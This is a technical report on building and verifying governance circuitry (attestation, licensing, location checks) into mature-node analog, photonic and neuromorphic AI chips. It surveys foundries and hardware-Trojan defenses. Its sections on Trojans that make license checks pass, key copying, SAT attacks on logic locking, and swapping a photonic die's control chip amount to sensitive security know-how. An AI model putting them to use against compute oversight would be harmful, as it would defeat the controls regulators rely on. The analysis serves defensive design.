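# Trusted Fabrication of Governance Circuitry on Mature-Node AI Chips

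## What governance circuitry is and who could tamper with it

Governance circuitry is the part of an AI chip that lets an outsider check facts about the chip or limit what its owner can do with it. It can prove the chip's identity and which firmware (built-in low-level software) it runs, help locate it, or limit its speed until the owner has a valid license. Two groups have promoted the idea. American policymakers, who restrict exports of advanced AI chips, want to know where the exported chips end up. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI want rival states to be able to check each other's compliance.

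Most proposals concern the most advanced data-center chips, which a few manufacturers produce. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, relies on this concentration, since only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanisms into every cutting-edge AI chip. The argument does not apply to mature nodes, which are older manufacturing processes at 28 nanometers or larger. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length in nanometers. Smaller numbers generally mean more tightly packed transistors, and the most advanced nodes are at about 2 nanometers. Many AI chips that compute with continuous electrical signals (analog chips), with light (photonic chips) or with circuits modeled on nerve cells (neuromorphic chips) are made on mature nodes by many companies, some of them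 Chinese, so no single trusted manufacturer can vouch for all of them.

### A chip that signs challenges and needs a license

For example, a chip could use a stored secret key to sign any challenge an outsider sends, and run at full speed only while it holds a valid license.

Attestation relies on signatures: a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or state, and an outsider can check it. The outsider, or verifier, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, a matching number that anyone may know. Because the random number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer. Commercial chips sign more than a random number. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by a research organization that works on blockchain systems, describes the usual sequence. When the chip powers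 on, a small circuit inspects the firmware and signs a report on it. An attestation service, which received the chips' public keys during manufacturing, checks the report and issues a certificate.

That small circuit is the root of trust. It holds the device's keys, and the chip's other security checks depend on it, so a fault in it undermines them all. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip of 2022, has a root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and a startup process that accepts only signed firmware.

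Location verification uses the same exchange, but servers at known locations send the challenge and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, or within about 1,000 kilometers if the signal traveled through optical fiber. Using several servers narrows the area. An owner can delay the answers, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a sign that the chip may be somewhere forbidden. Speeding up the answers is more useful to the owner. Verifiers have to allow for slow, indirect internet routes, so an owner with a private fiber line can make a chip look nearer to the server than it is.

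Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report a rudimentary working prototype on the H100 and estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They note that the method works only once someone has installed and connected the chip, so it cannot detect a chip in a warehouse. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a research center at Georgetown University, is less favorable. It rates the approach as feasible at a non-trivial cost, with significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

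Offline licensing is the enforcement part of the example, and O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license is a short file containing a license number, the ID of the chip it is meant for, and the amount of computing the chip may do, for instance as a number of clock cycles. The license provider, perhaps a regulator, signs the file with a private key, and the chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Before accepting a license, the chip checks the signature, confirms that the device ID matches its own, and rejects any license number lower than the last one it used. The meter then counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the throttle limits the chip's performance, to 1 percent in a RAND proposal that Ansari describes. Intel already sells something similar commercially, called Intel On Demand, in which customers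 buy licenses that unlock certain functions of their chips.

The circuits can be small. One published design in Ansari's review checks a license signature with about 9,000 logic gates, or 40,000 transistors. Even on a modest chip of 100 million transistors, that is 0.04 percent. Ansari doubts that this many transistors would be enough once designers add protection against physical attack.

Signing depends on keeping the chip's key secret. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who can read the key can load it into a second device, put that device in a permitted country and have it sign in place of a chip that is somewhere else. The license check needs no secret inside the chip, but the circuit must remain as designed. Someone who replaces the stored public key with their own can issue licenses at will, and someone who cuts the connection between the meter and the throttle can use the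 chip without a license.

### From design code to the buyer

Engineers at the chipmaker start by writing design code that describes how data moves between storage elements and what logic acts on it. In the running example, some of that code describes the signing circuit, the license check, the meter and the throttle. Software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Software then turns the netlist into a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that gives the geometry of every layer of the chip.

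The chipmaker shares control of all these files with other companies. A few vendors supply the design software, and others license out ready-made blocks such as memory controllers. The foundry that will manufacture the chip provides the standard cells, which are finished layouts of single gates and storage elements that the software reuses many times across the chip. According to Flashbots, foundries' confidentiality agreements cover layout files, so a chipmaker that wants outsiders to compare its chips with the layout may have no right to release it.

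The foundry takes control once it receives the layout file. The foundry, or a mask shop working for it, produces the mask set, the stencils that print the chip's layers. It then builds up the layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many copies of the chip. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and manufacture chips, but a chipmaker without its own factory has to trust that the foundry's masks match the file. Packaging and testing contractors then cut the wafer into chips, seal each one in the labeled package that the buyer will receive, and check that it works. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to the chip in these steps.

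The secret key has to enter the chip somewhere along this route. Often a company generates the key outside the chip and burns it into tiny fuses, which lets that company keep a copy. Alternatively, the chip can produce its own key, either from electrical noise or from the small random differences that manufacturing leaves between any two chips. Flashbots favors combining both sources and generating the noise-based key only when the chip reaches its operator or undergoes verification, so that no one who handled the chip earlier could have copied that key. The timing matters because copying a key leaves no trace in the silicon, so inspection may never reveal the theft.

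### Who might want it to fail

The foundry is the adversary that hardware security researchers most often study. It holds the full geometry of the chip and could insert a hidden malicious change, called a hardware Trojan, before making the masks. In the running example, the Trojan might be a few extra gates that make the license check succeed whenever a particular number arrives, or a weakened noise source that makes the secret keys easy to guess. Because one change to the masks reaches every chip printed from them, Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips.

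A dishonest chipmaker has simpler options, such as leaving the circuit out and selling the chip under the same name, or faking the circuit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a root of trust may be a decoy, present on the chip but not functionally part of it. The chipmaker can also keep copies of keys, or use its normal firmware-signing authority to release an update that bypasses the license. An untrusted chipmaker is harder to deal with than an untrusted foundry, because an honest chipmaker can supply a good design to compare the foundry's product with. Baker and colleagues also consider a government that directs the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user to work together against the verifier, in which case none of them can serve as a check on the others.

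The chip's owner could also tamper with it, and has physical access for as long as an attack takes. Chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from other people, but here the user is the suspected attacker. Ansari groups owners by their resources. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs will mostly look for flaws in the firmware and license logic. Better-funded groups can buy equipment for side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as power draw, and for fault injection, which disturbs a running chip, for example with a voltage spike, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. Governments with specialized laboratories can open the package, probe single wires and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Existing products offer limited protection. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the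 H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The threat also depends on how much a chip's owner fears discovery. CNAS distinguishes covertly adversarial settings, in which attackers spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, from openly adversarial ones, in which they do not care about being caught. A chip that shows signs of tampering may deter a covert attacker if inspectors visit occasionally, but it will not stop an open one.

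Flashbots notes that dense modern chips are harder to probe and tamper with, but that Trojans also become harder to find as features shrink, because imaging has limited precision. A mature node therefore makes it easier for an inspector to find Trojans, but also easier for an owner to attack the chip.

The buyer may instead worry that the circuitry works but serves someone else. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over concerns that its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and it also opposes adding such controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that hackers would exploit, and cites the Clipper chip,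 a 1990s encryption chip from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip, and it never came into wide use.

CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or backdoor, since licenses and attestation can operate in the open. This reasonably addresses the fear of hidden functions but does less for a buyer who worries about dependence. Whoever signs the licenses can severely slow the chip by declining to sign the next one, even if the contract discloses this power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes designs in which anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set its rules. Sharing control over the rules might reassure some buyers, but they would still need evidence that the chip accepts rules only from the agreed parties.

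### Three questions for the evidence

Anyone relying on governance circuitry needs to know whether the circuit is present in the chips people use, whether it matches the agreed design with nothing missing or added, and whether it can withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

Presence is the easiest to fake from the outside. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China. A signed answer to a challenge is much better evidence than a sticker, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using one to confirm what the labels indicate. However, a correct answer shows only that some device holding the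 right key replied, and a chip with a Trojan in its license check would also answer correctly.

To check the match, Baker and colleagues would first delayer sample chips, removing the material layer by layer and imaging each layer, and compare the manufactured layout with the claimed layout. The next step is to check that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist. If the chipmaker is under suspicion too, someone must also establish that the claimed design contains no backdoor, because a foundry can perfectly reproduce a design that has one. The same check would help the buyer who worries that the chip contains something beyond what the parties agreed. But delayering destroys the chip, so it provides direct evidence only about the samples, and the verifier must have reason to think that the remaining chips came from the same masks.

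A chip can pass all of those checks and still have security that its owner can defeat. If the agreed signing circuit leaks its key through power draw, every faithful copy leaks it too. Conversely, a security circuit may survive years of expert attack in the laboratory, but the chipmaker may leave it out of the chips it ships, or the foundry may add a few gates that give the owner access without an attack.

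## Where analog, photonic and neuromorphic AI chips are made

Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies each input by a weight, a number learned in training, and adds up the results. Ordinary AI chips do this with digital logic. An analog chip can instead store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and apply each input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up when they flow into a shared wire. Photonic chips do something similar with light, using modulators to set the brightness of each beam and detectors to convert the combined light into electrical current.

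Neuromorphic chips compute with brief pulses and use energy mainly when sending one. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these chips also keep each artificial neuron's state next to the weights that update it, which avoids moving data to and from a separate memory. Many neuromorphic chips are fully digital.

### Twelve chips and their makers

The table gives each foundry's home country, which may not be where the factory is. "Not named" means the developer's accounts discussed in this section do not name the foundry.

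| Chip and developer | Type | Process node | Foundry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, Lightelligence (China) | Photonic | 28 nm control chip, separate photonic chip | Not named | On sale |
| PACE 2, Lightelligence (China) | Photonic | Not given | Not named | On sale |
| Envise, Lightmatter (US) | Photonic | 12 nm control logic, separate photonic chips | Not named | Working prototype |
| Photonic tensor processor, academic | Photonic | imec's iSiPP50G photonics process | imec (Belgium) | Research |
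| HERMES, IBM (US) | Analog, with digital control | 14 nm | IBM (US) | Research |
| BrainScaleS-2, Heidelberg University (Germany) | Neuromorphic, part analog | 65 nm | TSMC (Taiwan) | Research |
| TrueNorth, IBM (US) | Neuromorphic, digital | 28 nm | Samsung (South Korea) | Research, retired |
| Akida AKD1000, BrainChip (Australia) | Neuromorphic, digital | 28 nm | TSMC (Taiwan) | On sale |
| Tianjic, Tsinghua University (China) | Neuromorphic and conventional hybrid | 28 nm | UMC (Taiwan) | Research |
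| Darwin3, Zhejiang University (China) | Neuromorphic, digital | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries (US) | Research |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden and Manchester universities | Neuromorphic, digital | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries (US) | Research, some commercial systems |
| Loihi 2, Intel (US) | Neuromorphic, digital | Intel 4, an advanced node | Intel (US) | Research |

Five of the twelve have electronics at 28 nanometers or larger. SpiNNaker2 and Darwin3 are just below that size, although the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) notes that some definitions of mature nodes begin at 22 nanometers.

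No row lists a Chinese foundry, even though four of the chips are Chinese designs. The best evidence of Chinese manufacturing comes from a draft prospectus that Lightelligence (2026) prepared for its Hong Kong share listing. The company says it works with several large domestic foundries on process design kits, the files of rules and ready-made components that a designer needs to use a foundry's process, and presents this work as protection against tightening export controls. However, the passage concerns photonic chips for data links, and Lightelligence does not identify the foundries that make its PACE processors, so an outsider would not know which factory to vet.

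A chip can also be on sale without selling in high volume. Lightelligence, citing the research firm Frost & Sullivan, claims to have shipped more optical computing chips than any other company. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* puts the company's 2025 revenue at RMB 106 million ($15.5 million). Products that link processors together brought in RMB 75.6 million of that, so optical computing brought in at most about RMB 31 million. The company's prospectus puts the whole Chinese market for optical computing products at RMB 63.7 million (about $9 million) in 2025, and the chips' share of Chinese AI inference chips at under 0.5 percent. Frost & Sullivan expects that share to reach 20 percent by 2040, but that is a very long-range forecast in a document meant to attract investors.

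Lightmatter has moved further from computing. In *A New Kind of Computer*, its founder Nick Harris presents the photonic processor as a look at the future and writes that the company is now committed to connecting chips to each other.

Neuromorphic systems have grown larger, but mostly in laboratories. China's Darwin Monkey has 960 custom chips and more than two billion artificial neurons, and draws about 2,000 watts. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a wafer-scale member of the same family, and *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger, 2025) describes a way to connect many BrainScaleS-2 chips. According to the survey *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), data centers are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips alongside Nvidia's soon, because the field lacks the hardware and software to support them. Most neuromorphic chips also run models first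 trained on conventional hardware. For now, governance circuitry on these chips would cover very little of the world's AI computing, so the case for studying it depends on how far the technology spreads.

### Why older processes suit these chips

Analog circuits gain little from smaller transistors because they need precision. Two transistors with the same design never come out exactly alike, and a mismatch between them becomes an error in the calculation. For the voltage at which a transistor switches on, a standard approximation is

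σ = A / √(W × L)

where σ is the typical mismatch between two neighboring transistors, W and L are the width and length of each transistor, and A is a constant of the process. To halve the mismatch, a designer must make the transistors four times as large. Newer processes have often lowered A, but not by enough to let precise analog circuits shrink as fast as digital ones. They also run at lower voltages, which leaves less room between the largest usable signal and the noise.

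The wavelength of light limits how small the components of a photonic chip can be. These chips commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,310 or 1,550 nanometers. Inside silicon, the longer wavelength shrinks to about 450 nanometers, and the channels that guide the light have to be roughly that wide. Modulators and bends take up far more space. A process that can print much smaller transistors does not change this, although accurate printing still helps because rough edges scatter light. Lightelligence describes its photonic computing units as less constrained by the manufacturing process. PACE 2 has more than 40,000 photonic components on 600 square millimeters, or about 67 per square millimeter, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on roughly 800 square millimeters, or about 100 million per square millimeter.

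Memory also restricts the choice of process. Many analog chips hold their weights in memory cells that keep their contents without power, and foundries offer such cells only on certain processes. Flash memory built into logic chips has not shrunk much below 28 nanometers. The American company Mythic used flash on a 40-nanometer process for its analog processor. HERMES, at 14 nanometers, uses phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material. IBM could add this memory because it has its own research production line.

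Older processes are also cheaper to design for, partly because their masks cost less. This matters a lot to a university or startup that will sell few chips.

The digital parts of these systems benefit from smaller transistors, which explains most of the exceptions. Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so Intel could use one of its most advanced processes at the time. Envise combines photonic cores with 12-nanometer control logic, and Lightmatter counts 50 billion transistors and one million photonic components in the package. A photonic computer can therefore include a large and fairly modern digital chip, which would make it misleading to call the whole system "mature-node".

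### Many foundries, and a growing Chinese share

It is hard to count the companies that could make such chips, because foundries offer different processes. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) covers 20 companies that manufacture only for others, plus Samsung and Intel, which also make their own chips. At least eight of the 20 are Chinese, and the rest are based in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, Israel and Europe. Fewer are options for any one chip, since some specialize in sensors or power electronics and Japan's Rapidus is pursuing leading-edge manufacturing.

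More companies are entering 28-nanometer production. According to TrendForce (2026), China's Nexchip announced in March 2026 that it had finished developing a 28-nanometer logic process, and it plans a factory for 40- and 28-nanometer chips that could process 55,000 wafers a month.

The most recent estimate of China's share near 28 nanometers comes from the industry association SEMI China. Its president, Lily Feng, puts China at 37 percent of world manufacturing capacity for 22- to 40-nanometer chips in 2026, rising to 42 percent by 2028, according to The Financial Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026). Other estimates use different definitions:

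| Measure | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or output at 28 to 65 nm | 18% in 2020, 31.5% in 2023 | IC Insights, cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| Production of all mature-node chips | 34% in 2024 | TrendForce, cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| Capacity at 22 to 40 nm | 37% in 2026, 42% by 2028 (forecast) | SEMI China |

The US Trade Representative, which investigated China's chip policies as a possible ground for tariffs, projected a higher share. It expected China to have about half of the world's capacity for "foundational logic" chips by 2029, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* gives a lower forecast, for foundries at that node alone. Most of these numbers are consistent with a share of one-third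 to two-fifths today. They all describe capacity for every kind of chip, and nobody publishes how much of it goes to analog, photonic or neuromorphic AI.

China's share will probably keep growing. TrendForce, a market research firm, attributes nearly 70 percent of the expansion in mature-node capacity on 12-inch wafers, the largest standard size, to Chinese foundries in *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026). TSMC, the largest foundry, plans to reduce its own mature-node 12-inch capacity over one to three years, and its customers are already asking other foundries for help. Moving to another foundry is routine but slow, since a new design typically needs nearly a year to go from finished layout to mass production. A chip that came from a vetted factory in one year may therefore come from a different one two years later.

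Photonic manufacturing is spreading too. UMC's Singapore factory delivered its first mass-produced photonic wafers to the designer SILITH in July 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *SILITH receives first mass-produced silicon photonics wafers from UMC's Singapore 12-inch fab*. Two months later, the Israeli foundry Tower announced high-volume shipments of photonic chips, according to Semiconductor Today's *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs*. Both products move data between processors and do no AI computing, but making them gives more foundries experience with the components that photonic processors use.

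The leading edge is far more concentrated. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names three companies with 2-nanometer processes: TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Factories in Taiwan had 68 percent of capacity at 16 nanometers and below in 2023, compared with 46 percent of foundry capacity overall, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. CNAS's plan relies on this concentration. Ansari warns that even at the leading edge, the opportunity to build in governance mechanisms is narrowing, because on-chip metering might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

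That opportunity has largely gone at mature nodes. A rule that bound every foundry in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe would still leave out more than a third of the capacity near 28 nanometers, and a chipmaker could avoid it by taking its design to China. The rule could still cover the chips that particular buyers accept. TrendForce says some customers already sort their suppliers into "Out of China" and "Back to China" chains.

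A foundry's nationality is also only a rough guide to who physically controls production. GlobalFoundries, for example, is an American company with factories in the United States, Europe and Singapore (Semiconductor Today, *SMART Photonics partners with GlobalFoundries to offer first open access foundry*).

### Where the digital logic sits

Governance circuitry consists mainly of ordinary digital logic and some protected memory for keys, so a designer would put it with the logic that a chip already has. This is simple in a digital neuromorphic chip because the whole chip is logic. SpiNNaker2, for example, consists of many small processor cores that run both neuromorphic and conventional neural networks (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*).

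Analog chips also need digital logic. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers, and digital circuits control the sequence of operations. In HERMES and BrainScaleS-2, these circuits are on the same piece of silicon as the analog ones. The foundry that makes the analog part would therefore also make the license check, using the same process. Space would not be a serious obstacle. At 65 nanometers, a simple logic gate takes up about 1.5 square micrometers, so the 9,000-gate signature checker from Ansari's review would cover about 0.014 square millimeters, not counting any protection against physical attack.

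Most photonic processors split the work between dies. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), written by Lightelligence employees, describes PACE, in which a photonic chip with more than 16,000 components performs the multiplication and a 28-nanometer electronic chip controls it. Thousands of tiny solder connections join the two chips face to face. Envise similarly stacks photonic cores on digital control dies, with six chips in one package. In either system, the governance circuitry would go on the electronic die, and the foundry that makes the photonic die would have no opportunity to alter it. Some proposals deliberately split chips this way for security.

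The split also lets someone bypass the circuitry by pairing the photonic die with a control chip that has no license check, since the photonic die has no logic to check what controls it. This would be hard for an owner. Lightmatter uses dedicated circuits to stabilize each of roughly one million photonic elements, so designing a replacement control chip would be a major project, and the owner would also have to separate and rejoin the dies. But the original chipmaker already has the control chip's design and could order a version without the check.

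Some research systems have even less protection. The photonic processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* gets its inputs and weights from a separate circuit board with a processor and a reprogrammable logic chip. Anyone with access to the board could reprogram or replace it, so a license check there would be little more secure than one in ordinary software.

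Photonics and logic can also share a die. GlobalFoundries' Fotonix process, which the company runs in New York, combines them on one 45-nanometer chip (Moyer, *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics*). Lightmatter uses Fotonix for its Passage M1000, which connects processors but does not compute. A photonic AI processor built this way would be harder to separate from its license check, but a single foundry would have the layout of both and could alter either one.

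## What theory says about chips from an untrusted foundry

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which activates under some condition, and a payload, which then changes what the chip does. In the running example, the trigger detects a particular number and the payload makes the license check succeed. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) sorts Trojans by how a foundry gets them into a layout. The foundry can add components, remove them, or replace logic that rarely affects the output with its own.

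An attacker can create a Trojan without adding logic, by thinning a wire or weakening a transistor so that the chip fails under heavy use. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues call such Trojans parametric in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry that makes an AI chip's arithmetic circuits wear out early, so that errors appear only after the chipmaker's final tests.

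Who could notice a Trojan depends on where it is inserted. A dishonest employee, a compromised design tool or a purchased block can introduce one into the design before the layout exists, and the finished chip will then match its layout file. Someone can also alter the file on its way to the foundry or after it arrives. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) notes that one employee with access to the files could do this without the rest of the foundry taking part.

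### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a Trojan activates only when a 64-bit input equals one secret value. The attacker knows the value and can trigger the Trojan with a single input, but a tester would have to guess among 2^64 values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At one billion random inputs per second, finding the right one would take about 585 years on average. An hour of testing would have a 1 in 5 million chance of finding it, and testing a thousand chips for a day each would raise the chance to only about 0.5 percent.

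Such a trigger is also small. Recognizing a fixed 64-bit number takes about 63 simple gates and some inverters, or roughly 400 transistors. If the trigger requires two such numbers in a row, the chance that random inputs set it off falls to 1 in 2^128 per attempt. Other triggers depend on a timer or the chip's age instead of its inputs.

Factory tests are more systematic than random inputs, but they are designed to find accidental defects in the original design. Many chips also test themselves when they power on, by running a fixed set of patterns and compressing the responses into a single number, often 32 bits long. Dubrova and colleagues explain that a foundry that knows the patterns can simulate about two billion variants of a Trojan and expect to find one that gives the correct number. They suggest making the patterns depend on a key programmed into the chip after manufacture. This blocks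 that attack, but a Trojan with the 64-bit trigger would still pass the test.

Measuring power draw or timing does little to detect small changes. According to Dubrova and colleagues, these methods typically miss any Trojan smaller than about a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the design. On a chip with 100 million transistors, that threshold is 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, far more than the trigger needs.

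### What the defenses assume about the attacker

A foundry with unlimited freedom could make a chip that differs from the design but passes every test anyone is likely to run. If the designer added a circuit to detect tampering, the foundry could alter that circuit too. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that there is no practical defense against an essentially unrestricted attacker.

Researchers therefore assume limits on what the attacker can do, and their results hold only within those limits. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the attacker only swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. Trippel and colleagues assume that the attacker only adds components, cannot enlarge the chip and must deliver it on the normal schedule of about three months. These limits are reasonable for a rogue employee but less so for a foundry whose government wants the Trojan, since the whole company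 could then cooperate and take more time.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds that none is enough alone. It recommends layering several and putting the most effort into the most critical chips.

### Splitting a chip between two foundries

In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a trusted foundry adds the rest of the wiring on top. The untrusted foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them, so it may not be able to tell which gates belong to the license check. The idea received early support from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) cites test chips that had almost no faults and lost about 5 percent of their performance. However, the two foundries'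 processes must fit together closely, and foundries willing to coordinate are hard to find.

The main objection is that attackers can often guess the missing wires. Layout software places connected gates near each other to save space and time, so an attacker can start by pairing loose ends that are close together. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) lists further clues, such as the direction an unfinished wire points and how much load a gate can drive. Perez and Pagliarini found that reported results range from almost perfect recovery of the netlist to little success. Circuit size probably explains some of this variation, since large circuits are harder to attack.

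*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes adding gates that work properly only when the trusted wiring supplies a secret key, and placing them so that their position reveals nothing about the key. The paper proves that this method is secure against a foundry that does not already have the netlist.

Governance circuitry may not meet that condition. Rival states that want to check an agreed design would have to share it, and then the foundry could probably get it too. Perez and Pagliarini consider split manufacturing virtually useless against a foundry that has the netlist, because matching the gates to it is easy. For this case, *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) proposes moving enough wires to the trusted layers that every gate looks the same as several others. An attacker who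 knows the design then has to guess which gate to change. Hiding each gate among more lookalikes requires moving more wires, which raises the cost.

Split manufacturing is also less useful for mature-node chips, because its purpose is to give designers access to transistors that no trusted foundry can make. A designer with access to a trusted 28-nanometer foundry could have it make the whole chip. A newer version might suit systems made of several chiplets. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes hiding the connections between chiplets in the interposer, the piece of silicon they sit on. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a trusted domestic factory could make the interposer on a mature node.

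### Locked and camouflaged logic

Logic locking makes a chip work only with a secret key. The designer adds gates, such as ones that each invert a signal unless one bit of the key is correct, and a trusted party loads the key after manufacture. Without the key, the netlist the foundry has computes the wrong function, which should make it harder for the foundry to choose a target for a Trojan.

An attacker who has the locked netlist and one working, unlocked chip can often find the key with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the unlocked chip and rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's. The attacker repeats these steps until all the remaining keys give the same outputs for every input.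 *Cute-Lock* (2025) reports that the attack broke almost all early locking schemes. A foundry has no unlocked chip during the first production run, but it can buy one before later runs.

Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key causes errors on very few inputs. Each test then rules out few keys, so finding a 64-bit key could take up to 2^64 tests. But a wrong key that fails on so few inputs works nearly as well as the right one. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) notes that attackers can settle for an approximate key, and that such locks leave a recognizable structure in the circuit. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), attacks broke four well-known kinds of lock with little computing effort but failed against schemes built on cryptographic functions.

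Even if the foundry does not break the logic locking, it could still insert a Trojan. It could ignore the locked logic and tap the memory that holds the keys. The foundry may recognize that memory from its regular layout.

Camouflaged gates look alike under a microscope but perform different functions. Designers use them against competitors who photograph a finished chip to copy it. The gates hide nothing from the foundry, which has to know each gate's function to make it. An outsider can also use the SAT attack to work out the functions, by treating each ambiguous gate as an unknown part of a key. In governance circuitry, camouflage could even be harmful, because it hinders inspectors as well as copiers.

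### Filling the empty space

A foundry needs room on the chip to add a Trojan. At 65 nanometers, the 63-gate trigger would take up about 100 square micrometers, so a square millimeter of free space could in principle hold about 10,000 of them. To leave less room, designers can pack the layout more tightly or fill the gaps with extra cells. These cells have to be tamper-evident, meaning a later test would reveal if the foundry had removed them.

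Filling the whole chip this way is infeasible because there is not enough room for the filler's own wires. Designers therefore fill the areas around security-critical logic first. Trippel and colleagues measured how well such defenses worked on more than 60 layouts of three designs: a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. Some of the defenses were ineffective, and others left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a Trojan. Trippel and colleagues recommend also crowding the wiring around critical signals, so that a Trojan has difficulty connecting to them. None of this stops a foundry from weakening or swapping components already there.

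### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes checking the chip's answers instead of trying to keep Trojans out. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) An untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, which performs a computation and proves that the result is correct. A trusted foundry makes a slower chip on an older process, the verifier, which checks each proof. The prover may misbehave in any way, but it can communicate only with the verifier.

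Their system, Zebra, is based on an interactive proof. The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, carried out on whole numbers modulo a large prime p. For a gate q in one layer, the correct value V(q) depends on the values W in the layer before it:

V(q) = Σ [ add(q,a,b) × (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(q,a,b) × W(a) × W(b) ]

The sum covers every pair of gates a and b in the earlier layer. The function add(q,a,b) equals 1 if gate q adds the outputs of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for multiplication. So only one term in the sum is nonzero, and it gives the value of gate q.

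Both sides then extend these functions to polynomials, which have values at many points that do not correspond to any gate. This helps the verifier because a single wrong gate value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so a check at one random point will almost certainly detect it. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends its claimed output. The verifier picks a random point and works out what the output layer's polynomial should equal there if the claim is true.
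2. By the formula above, that value is a large sum over the previous layer. The prover sends a short polynomial that gives the sum with one variable left open. The verifier checks that it agrees with the claimed total, then picks a random number for that variable.
3. They repeat this until every variable has a value. What remains is a claim about the previous layer's polynomial at a random point.
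4. They continue layer by layer until they reach the inputs, which the verifier knows and can check itself.

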